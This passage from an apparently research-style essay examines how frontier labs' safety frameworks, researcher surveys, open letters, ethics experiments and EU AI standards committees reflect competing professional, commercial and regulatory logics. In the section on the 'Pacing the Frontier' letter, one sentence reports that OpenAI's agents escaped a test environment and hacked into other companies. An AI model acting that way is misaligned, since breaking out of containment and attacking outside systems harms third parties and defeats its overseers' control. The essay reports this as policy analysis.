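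| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

The most common threats in the frameworks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, all typical concerns of the safety community. Only Cohere and NVIDIA list unlawful discrimination, a central concern of AI ethics, although other companies may address it in separate policies.

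The thresholds for biological weapons are similar in substance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's both refer to help for people with basic technical training. But the companies differ in how firmly they commit. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible, while xAI describes quantitative thresholds that it "may utilize". METR's comparison predates Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge in February 2026, so its count of eight for halting development may now be too high.

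Counting the elements in the frameworks makes them look stronger than they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same kind of document against 65 risk management criteria. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so higher scores are possible with practices already in use. METR found accountability arrangements in all 12 frameworks, but the median score for risk governance in this evaluation was 20 per cent. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

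Most of the frameworks contain almost nothing on how to discover unknown risks. Companies call risks "severe" or "acceptable" without stating measurable conditions, and for loss of control they tend to describe future research instead of specific safeguards. They often qualify important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry if one company lowers its own.

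These scores depend on the standard the researchers chose. Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, adapted their criteria from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-authored the assessment. The criteria draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their practices. The scores measure what a document commits a company to, not how dangerous its models are.

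A written commitment can also be a poor guide to practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary pledges that found companies had done most on marking AI-generated content and least on securing model weights. Eleven of the 12 newer frameworks include weight security. The study did not cover these frameworks, so it does not show that companies are breaking them, but it is a reason to check for decoupling between policy and practice.

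### Imitation, shared advisers or law

Any of the three sources of isomorphism could have made the frameworks alike, but the timing is evidence against law as the original cause. METR introduced the idea and Anthropic adopted it in 2023. More than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect only on 1 January 2026. Some companies may have anticipated the law, but the basic design was much older.

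Legislators seem to have adopted that design. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the American state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. This resembles Edelman's finding about courts and employers' own procedures.

Shared advisers and staff best explain the common design. On its page *Published company policies*, METR provides example frameworks and offers to support labs considering one. Karnofsky has worked on such policies with both METR and Anthropic. These links fit normative isomorphism. But METR chose the nine elements for the comparison, so it was likely to find similarities in the features it had promoted.

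Imitation probably helped too, since a company that needed a framework could read its rivals'. The published texts alone don't show whether companies copied each other or followed the same advice, because both produce similar wording. Drafts and correspondence would help distinguish the two, as would an unusual phrase or mistake that passed from one company's framework to another's. The Seoul commitments better explain why so many companies published frameworks. The commitments were voluntary, but companies made them in front of governments, so a company without a framework would have to explain why it had none.

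The law may now keep developers' frameworks alike. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and the National Law Review lists this requirement among those already in force. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic set out its plan before the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make those promises vague. Many of the frameworks were vague before the law existed, so the fines cannot be the original cause of the vagueness.

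### A sentence that a word count would misread

OpenAI's charter, one of the documents De and colleagues analysed, shows how much a document's vocabulary can differ from its decision rule. In it, OpenAI says that to deal effectively with the impact of artificial general intelligence on society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

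Suppose an analyst counts "capabilities", "safety" and "research" as professional terms, "policy" and "law" as regulatory, and "customers", "revenue" and "competitors" as commercial. The analyst would then record a sentence with two professional terms, one regulatory term and no commercial terms as following professional logic.

The sentence requires OpenAI to stay among the leaders. If a rival released a better model while OpenAI's testers wanted three more weeks, this requirement would favour catching up. It makes doing good conditional on the company's position relative to competitors, which is close to the corporate type in Thornton's typology, where legitimacy comes from the firm's market position. The sentence does not specify which test result would justify falling behind.

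Someone could still defend the rule on professional grounds, because researchers may need access to the most capable models to study their dangers. Elsewhere in the charter, OpenAI limits the rule by promising to help a safety-conscious project that is close to building such AI first, instead of racing against it. An analyst therefore has to read the sentence together with the rest of the charter and compare both with what OpenAI did when a rival was ahead.

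Coding decision rules would take longer than counting words but would be more informative. Two analysts could independently record, for each commitment, what triggers it, who decides, what that person must do, and which reasons permit an exception. The statement "We take safety seriously" would yield no entries. A clause requiring a named officer to stop a release after a specified test result would yield three, and an exception for competitors' behaviour would add a fourth. Researchers could then compare these entries with later releases to see which clauses companies followed when doing so was expensive.

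## Surveys and experiments on developers' norms

A company's published documents are weak evidence of what its developers believe, because lawyers and communications staff help write them. In surveys, researchers can ask developers directly. In experiments, they can also test whether a belief affects conduct by changing one feature of people's situation and recording whether they act differently.

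### What AI researchers say they believe

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest surveys of the field. In summer 2024 the team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen researchers who had written AI preprints. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, which gives the reported response rate of 7.6 per cent, but the team analysed only 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of those invited. Of these respondents, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or the public sector.

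Two-thirds of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be accountable for the systems' effects. Most wanted advanced models to be open source, although the survey did not define the term. A majority also thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. In an earlier survey of language-technology researchers, 74 per cent said the private sector had too much influence on the field, according to IFLScience.

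Among industry researchers, 43 per cent thought companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, close to the 47 per cent of academics who thought so. If employers strongly shaped their researchers' norms, the two sectors should disagree most where a norm would cost companies money, and asking every author and artist for permission would be expensive. Industry researchers were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about AI, and to name hype as their main worry (7 per cent against 4).

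These small differences suggest that both sectors share a professional logic, but the sample favours that result. O'Donovan and colleagues invited people who had written preprints, so the industry respondents came from the part of industry that still publishes. Product managers and engineers who never write papers were unlikely to be invited.

The survey contains less about safety work. When asked for their greatest worry, about 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment or control, while 11 per cent named malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology. However, a question about a single worry can't show whether someone who worries most about fraud also wants companies to test for loss of control.

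Other large surveys mostly ask for forecasts. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and another 1,580 in 2024 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). O'Donovan and colleagues object that such surveys treat researchers as able to predict the future. A forecast is also weak evidence of what someone thinks a company ought to do.

The results of all these surveys depend on who answers. Margaret Mitchell, one of the researchers who proposed model cards, ignored her invitation to an AI Impacts survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggests that the people who reply are more junior or more eager to be heard. The published version of the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), reports similar response rates for most groups. This is reassuring about the groups the researchers could compare, but it does not rule out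 a bias towards people with strong opinions.

### What experts wanted from labs in 2023

A much smaller survey asked about specific safety practices. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to respond to 50 statements about what labs that aim to build AGI should do, and 51 replied. On average, 85 per cent of respondents agreed with a given statement. Agreement reached 98 per cent for seven practices, including risk assessment before deployment, outside audits of models, red teaming, and an internal review of possible harms before publishing research.

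This near-unanimity partly reflects who was asked and how the statements were worded. Schuett and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, chose people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they acknowledge a likely bias towards experts they knew. They also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. An expert can support "red teaming" without saying how long it should last or whether its results should be able to stop a launch. The people in the invented company disagree about these details.

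Lab staff agreed with the statements more than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. Schuett and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but their test seems to overstate the certainty. It compares every member of one group with every member of the other, so with 25 lab staff and 13 academics its statistic could not exceed 25 × 13 = 325. The published figure is 325,295, so they must have counted each person's many ratings as separate observations, although someone who agrees with one safety practice will probably agree with others.

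Some individual statements divided the sectors in a more interesting way.

| Labs should… | Lab staff | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let other labs scrutinise their work | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Notify a state body before deploying a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify affected parties before deployment | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

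Lab staff were the most supportive of scrutiny by other experts and the least supportive of notifying the state. They also supported pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities less strongly than other respondents did (1.4 against 1.9). This pattern is consistent with lab staff accepting professional authority over their work more readily than regulatory authority. But none of these differences was statistically significant, and Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons. Lab staff may instead have doubted that any state body could have handled such a notice in 2023.

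### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people working at companies that build frontier models published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among their employers. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

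The signatories ask the US government to support work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in CNN, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), they want the means to slow development if that ever becomes necessary, which is a weaker request than the CNN headline suggests. So someone could sign and still believe that their employer should train its next model as fast as possible.

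The letter is therefore good evidence of a limited norm, that developers and governments should prepare for a joint slowdown, but weaker evidence that the signatories put safety ahead of profit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a game in which every player gains if all hold back, but a player who holds back alone loses. In the incentive model, a rule that slows everyone reduces r, the profit lost by waiting, so an executive who cared only about profit could also sign the letter.

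Signing was also fairly safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and OpenAI supported the letter's aim in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Employees risk little by agreeing with their leaders in public, and some may sign because their colleagues have. The timing probably helped too, because a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. Axios reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, so the pause is not evidence that the letter had any influence.

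Nobody knows what share of developers the signatories represent. Google and Meta employ tens of thousands of people, most of whom do not build frontier models, so even the right denominator is unclear. The count also omits people who want an immediate halt, who may have found the letter too weak, and people who oppose any slowdown, who had no reason to sign.

Letters that oppose an employer's plans are better evidence of norms that staff hold independently. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* describes a letter in which nearly a thousand employees urge their companies to resist American military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use. Both companies were reportedly negotiating a military arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, so the employees were opposing business their employers wanted. In an earlier letter, current and former staff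 of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation and said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a letter that defended open-weight models by appealing to the open-source tradition of building on one another's work. Anthropic instead published its own position, which stressed the danger of misuse and denied that it had ever wanted a ban. Most of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents leaned towards the letter's community logic, so statements from frontier labs may be a poor guide to the views of AI researchers elsewhere.

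### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

Developers often say their own values matter in their work. Everyone interviewed for *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) said that personal values guided their decisions, especially about privacy. They also stressed that they needed support from their organisations.

Some developers now write such values into instructions for AI coding agents. Gao (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, studied 40,079 configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 39 per cent contained statements related to ethics. These statements dealt mainly with accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability, and usually concerned developers and maintainers, less often end users. This focus resembles the reciprocity of community logic more than a duty to the public. Gao did not test whether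 the agents follow the instructions.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a formal statement of professional norms changes what people decide. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, who imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. Roughly half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the code of the ACM, an association of computing professionals, and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 situations drawn from real dilemmas.

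The code had no statistically significant effect in any of the situations. In one, a developer could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office to finish the work. Among professionals, 84 per cent chose to stay late whether or not they had seen the code.

The study was too small to rule out moderate effects. It compared 49 professionals who saw the code with 56 who didn't. Groups of that size give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 27 percentage points, assuming about half of a group would choose a given action. In the situation about a duty to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose a particular action, compared with 59 per cent of those who didn't. That 12-point difference would matter in practice if it were real, but it could easily be due to chance.

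The comparison also weakens the study as a test of professional logic, because the company's ethical standards were prominent in both groups. McNamara and colleagues tested what the text of a code adds when people already know that their employer cares about ethics, but not what happens when the employer has other priorities. They also measured only intentions, and stating these had no consequences for participants.

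Nineteen students recognised a situation based on the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars appear cleaner during inspections. None of them said they would write such software, while the other students were significantly more willing to. This encouraging side result may mean that knowing about a scandal makes people more careful, but the researchers did not assign that knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

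### Reminding people of their profession

In a priming experiment, researchers bring an idea or identity to people's minds and then observe how they behave. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) reports one such experiment with about 200 bank employees. Some were asked about their jobs, and a control group was asked about topics unrelated to banking. All of them then tossed a coin in private and reported the results, which determined how much money they won. Honest reports would show wins about half the time, so the researchers could detect cheating in a group without knowing who had cheated.

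In a conference summary, Cohn (2015) reports that employees of a large international bank were honest on average in the control group, but a significant proportion became dishonest after being reminded of their profession. Cohn and colleagues found no such effect among students or employees in other industries, and concluded that the culture of banking weakened the norm of honesty.

This design separates the effect of a logic from that of an incentive better than the other evidence on developers. Both groups could win the same money with the same chance of getting caught, so if only incentives mattered, they would cheat equally. The design also shows why a professional identity differs from a professional logic. If thinking about their jobs made bankers cheat more for money, their professional identity had probably activated a commercial logic. Reminding AI engineers of their jobs might likewise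 make them think of careful testing or the next launch, depending on the company.

Later work reduces confidence that the effect is general. A 2019 replication by Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo, with bankers in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific, did not find that the reminder made them significantly more dishonest. Banking cultures may differ between places, or the original result may have been partly due to chance. Either way, researchers should not assume that an effect found in one company holds throughout an industry.

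Cohn has suggested a professional oath for bankers, supported by ethics training and suitable financial incentives. The study of the ACM code is a reason to doubt that an oath alone would achieve much.

Glaser, Fast and colleagues (2016) applied priming to institutional logics. They propose that people learn a logic as a network of linked mental schemas, and that different situations can activate different networks, which they call "institutional frame switching". They present two experiments as evidence that one such schema can drive action. Frame switching would explain how the same person can argue from a professional logic in a test review and a commercial one in a sales meeting. But the theory is about people in general, and the strength of the effect among developers with a deadline is unknown.

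### An experiment for AI developers

No experiment measuring how an institutional logic affects AI developers' conduct appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The closest is a survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, about whether AI could have experiences of its own. They randomly assigned AI researchers to three groups. One was told there would be safeguards, another was told there would be none, and the third was told nothing about safeguards. The survey measured the researchers' attitudes but not their conduct.

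A feasible experiment could pay developers and evaluators from AI companies a fixed fee to examine a model's test records and decide whether to approve its release. The records would contain a planted flaw that makes the model look safer than it is. The experiment would measure whether participants report the flaw before approving the release, which is harder to fake than an opinion about safety.

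Before the task, one group would answer questions about colleagues whose technical judgement they respect, a second about their employer's customers and rivals, and a third about their leisure time. Half of each group, chosen at random, would also earn a bonus for finishing quickly. The essential comparison is between groups with the same pay but different questions. If the questions changed how many people reported the flaw, a logic would have had an effect separate from pay. If only the bonus changed it, the incentive model would be enough to explain the result. Developers from outside AI should do the same task, to show whether the effect is specific to AI companies.

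An experiment with about 175 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point difference between two sets of questions. Finding no difference would not refute the theory, because a few minutes of questions are a weak substitute for years of working at a company.

With a larger sample, the experiment could also test whether the bonus has more effect on people who have just thought about customers and rivals, much as competition had more effect on publishers under the market logic. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take roughly four times as many participants, or about 700 in each group. Recruiting that many would probably require help from the companies, which would need to agree in advance to let the researchers publish any result.

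## Committee records: who writes AI standards and by what rules

A technical standard is a written specification that organisations agree to follow so that their products work together or reach the same quality. Engineers have written standards for more than a century, mostly for physical products. Committees are now writing them for AI, including standards for how a company should look for bias or decide whether a risk is acceptable. Studying a committee's work can add to surveys of individuals' beliefs by showing whose beliefs end up in a text that others have to use.

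Four bodies write rules or guidance of this kind for AI companies, with very different legal force.

| Body | Who decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the joint AI committee of two European standards organisations | National standards bodies, after experts write a draft | Voluntary, but can give a presumption of compliance with EU law |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI committee of two international standards organisations | National standards bodies | None on its own |
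| NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Its own staff, after public comment | None on its own |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | None |

Officials have the most control at NIST. Companies can comment on its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, but they have no vote. The framework is voluntary, but lawmakers can give it legal weight. Texas, for example, made following NIST's guidance part of a possible defence under its AI law.

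SC 42's standards often become European ones. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites a 2023 report that CEN had taken 35 per cent of its standards directly from ISO, and CENELEC 81 per cent of its from IEC.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, but states many of them in general terms. The detail comes from harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission requests. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

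Officials have the most influence at the beginning and end of the process. The European Commission decides what to request, and made its first request for AI standards in May 2023. JTC 21 then gives each topic to a working group, whose experts write a draft and seek consensus. Engineers and company delegates have an advantage at this stage because drafting takes time and technical knowledge. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the work often starts with an empty page, so people whose employer already has an internal policy can decide how the draft is framed. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials observe the work and explain the law but do not draft.

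National standards bodies then open the draft to a public enquiry. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that countries had 12 weeks to vote and comment on the first AI Act standard, and that 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment. Anyone in a member country can send comments through the national body. Civil society groups can try to persuade others at this stage, but only the national bodies vote, each following a position agreed in its own "mirror committee". A company with offices in several countries can join several mirror committees.

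A second, formal vote normally follows. Commission officials then assess whether the standard does what the law requires and can refuse to cite it. National governments and the European Parliament can still object after the Commission cites it.

### Risk management from law to draft

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not define "acceptable". The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that JTC 21's working group on the topic had to deal with more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft, and that it set aside contributions for a catalogue of AI risks to save time. The group finished its draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry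 (ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2026).

The resulting text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A provider must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, identify hazards, estimate and test the risks, reduce them, and evaluate what remains. The draft does not specify an acceptable level of risk. Its discussion of criteria for fundamental rights is in an annex marked "informative", which means it offers guidance and adds no requirements.

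Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. In tests with equally qualified applicants, it recommends 30 per cent of the men for interview and 26 per cent of the women. If the company's criterion allows a gap of up to five percentage points, the company can judge the risk acceptable. A rival with a limit of three points would have to change its software. Both companies could be following the draft, as long as each can support its criterion with evidence.

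A judge hearing a complaint from a woman whose application was rejected would ask how the software had treated her and whether the law allowed it. An assessor applying the standard would check whether the provider had set suitable criteria, run its tests and met its own limit. For most high-risk systems, that assessor works for the provider, because the Act allows companies to assess themselves. Discrimination law still applies, but the applicant may never find out that there was a gap.

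Treating a right as something to settle by technical consensus moves attention from the person affected to the company's process. Shrishak warned that a company could complete every step of the process and still cause the harm. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, also told Corporate Europe Observatory that process standards tend to make outcomes harder to enforce. Such a gap between a practice and its intended result would be a form of decoupling.

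The planned standard on bias raises a similar problem. According to ETUC, its scope includes bias that the provider and the organisation using the system consider unwanted under their own specification. Applicants may care most about a bias that neither of them objects to.

### Who takes part

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added a few from posts and conference profiles. It found 143 people, of whom 54 represented companies, 24 consultancies, 23 universities or think tanks, and 13 civil society. It counted companies and consultancies together as 55 per cent of the total.

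The committee's survey in March 2025 seems to contradict this. The European Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had told the campaigners that industry was still in the majority.

The way consultants were classified could explain much of the difference. If the campaigners had counted them as independents, as the survey may have done, only 54 of their 143 people would represent companies and 62 per cent would not. Whether that would be fair depends on who pays the consultants, which they do not have to declare publicly. The survey results are on a platform closed to the public, so outsiders cannot check the survey's categories or how many people answered.

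Neither source covers all of the committee's experts. The Commission put their number at over 200, and CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that more than 300 attended the meeting in May 2025. Consultants who want clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee membership online, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions it.

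Some national committees publish their membership lists, which give firmer figures. Industry holds more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch committees. Two of the British committee's 89 members come from civil society. Long lists can overstate how many people do the work. An official on one national committee said that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

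Several insiders described delegates of different countries who all worked for one company and defended its position. One insider had seen people from seven countries raise their hands and give similar opinions, and then realised that they all had the same line manager.

Money and time help to explain who takes part. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and one non-profit participant needed nine months to get access to documents. The EU gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including AI. JTC 21 alone had 35 standards in development in July 2026, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Even reading a draft can be expensive, since the German edition of the one on risk management costs at least €173.40 (DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026)).

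Small companies face some of the same obstacles. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (*Making digital regulation work*, 2025) also find that participation and influence are unbalanced, and warn that standards could keep start-ups out of the market. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so this criticism also comes from within the industry.

### Confidentiality

CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants who use information that isn't in the official minutes to name other participants or their employers without those people's consent. The minutes are not public. The Commission, as quoted by the European Ombudsman, justifies this on grounds of personal data protection and copyright. These rules may let experts speak more freely, but they also limit what a researcher who joined a delegation could report.

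In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had not decided that question. Her inquiry was still open in October.

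### From presence to influence

Membership counts show only who could have influenced a standard's text, so researchers have to trace a disputed idea into the wording to find out who did. The best-documented case is ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI within an organisation.

An expert who worked on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed to use an SC 42 standard for the AI Act's requirement on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at SC 42 and was JTC 21's editor for the same item. In the standard, risk meant risk to the organisation, which would have let a company weigh people's rights against its own opportunities and profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable because the Act is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

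JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, keeping the international text where it fitted. The draft standard on risk management is also explicitly not intended for managing the risks organisations face. On this point regulatory logic prevailed over commercial logic, despite the number of company representatives. The most likely reason is that the Commission could refuse to cite a standard, which would have made it much less useful to the companies.

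The companies may still have gained time, because the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected, without offering direct evidence, that large companies wanted delays so that the work would stay at the international level.

Researchers cannot tell from one dispute who usually wins. They would need successive drafts, the comments on each draft and the names of the commenters' employers. They could then count whose proposals survived and check whether a company succeeded because it had many delegates or because it offered better technical arguments.

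### Expertise and value judgements

The Commission defends the committees by arguing that writing standards requires people who know how companies build AI, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It rejected a proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups to the committees, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude anyone employed by an AI provider. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation, a critic of the process, accepts that a law containing every technical detail would be even more complex.

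She objects to private organisations making decisions about fundamental rights. According to Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, whom Corporate Europe Observatory cites, the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards as evidence of compliance with such rights. Earlier standards covered questions such as whether a toy could catch fire, which an engineer can measure. An engineer can also measure the gap between male and female applicants, but cannot determine from that measurement how large a gap is fair.

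A committee is well placed to decide how to measure the gap and how many test cases to use, but elected lawmakers or accountable officials should decide how large a gap the law tolerates. The risk-management draft leaves that value judgement to each provider. A practical reason is that one limit could hardly suit both hiring software and a medical device, though separate limits for particular uses would solve that problem. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" where standards fall short, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

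### Delays and the postponement of the high-risk duties

CEN and CENELEC first had until April 2025 to adopt the standards, and then until August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. The Commission attributes the delay mainly to a shortage of technical expertise. Its review of the drafts in February 2025 also found problems with their scope, level of technical detail and how they fitted together.

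In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to finish six late drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group would complete them, and a draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then be held for the next version. This saves months, but it weakens the enquiry, when people outside the committee have the most say.

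A month later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until standards and other support were available. Under that plan, slow committees could have postponed those duties, within limits. The National Law Review reported that the version that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The missing standards were a practical reason for the change, but the Commission also wanted to reduce costs for business. In July 2026 Hallensleben told a conference in Shanghai that European AI standards were moving from "regulatory alignment towards market empowerment" (CEN-CENELEC (2026)). This is commercial language, although Hallensleben may have chosen it to suit an industry audience.

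By December 2026 the standards were far from complete. CEN and CENELEC had published EN 18286 in the summer, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first harmonised standard for the Act. But the announcement does not mention a citation in the Official Journal, and without one the standard gives no presumption of conformity. A June catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), classed the standard as "Not Harmonized". The German enquiry on risk management did not close until 11 November.

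CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the standard that covers logging (currently the draft *prEN 18229-1*) on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties begin. Kilian and colleagues estimate that companies need at least 12 months to implement the standards, so even after the postponement, some companies may have half the time they need and may ask for another delay.

### Rules that frontier labs make for themselves

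The standards for high-risk systems are of limited use for deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release, because the AI Act covers general-purpose models mainly through a separate code of practice. Frontier labs also develop shared practices through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members compare ways of testing for dangerous capabilities, publish reports on topics like frontier safety frameworks, and have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models.

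The Forum has advantages over a formal committee. Its members' staff work on frontier models, and they can agree on a method without waiting for standards bodies in 34 countries to vote. This suits a professional logic, but the member companies also compete with one another and share an interest in rules they can afford to follow.

The Forum holds no public enquiry and gives outsiders no vote. The Commission could refuse companies a definition of risk that suited them, but no official has a comparable power over the Forum's reports. Those reports may still gain legal weight if a regulator or court treats them as evidence of what a careful company does. Edelman's research describes a similar process, in which American judges came to accept employers' own procedures.

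## Legal and administrative records: how regulators and government evaluators work

Officials who oversee AI also face competing demands. Governments expect them to protect people's rights and safety, help domestic companies grow, and keep dangerous technology from hostile states. All three aims fit the state type in Thornton's typology, since an official can defend each by citing a public mandate. But they can lead to different decisions. Suppose a government tester finds that a new model can break into bank networks. An official responsible for public safety might ask the developer to delay the release. One who promotes industry might prefer a private warning, and one who works on national security might want to keep the finding secret so the government can use it.

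European lawmakers combined two of these aims in the Digital Omnibus, which in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), most high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. The exemption spares companies the cost of adapting old products, but the law also added prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools.

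*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that members of the Advisory Forum, which advises the European Commission on the Act, elected two co-chairs in November. One is from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and represents non-commercial views, and the other is from a Portuguese AI company and represents commercial ones. Sarkar and Faik count separate roles like these as one sign of a true hybrid, although the forum can only advise.

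### From safety to security

The British government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. When they announced the change, ministers emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They also gave it a new team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office. On the same day, the government made Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, a partner in its plans for growth, and the two agreed to explore how AI could improve public services.

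The American institute, part of NIST, lost its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, in February 2025 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing, and told it to assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI therefore both tests companies' models and defends those companies' interests abroad. In September 2025, it published an evaluation that found the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. That conclusion may be correct, but it also suited both national security and industrial policy.

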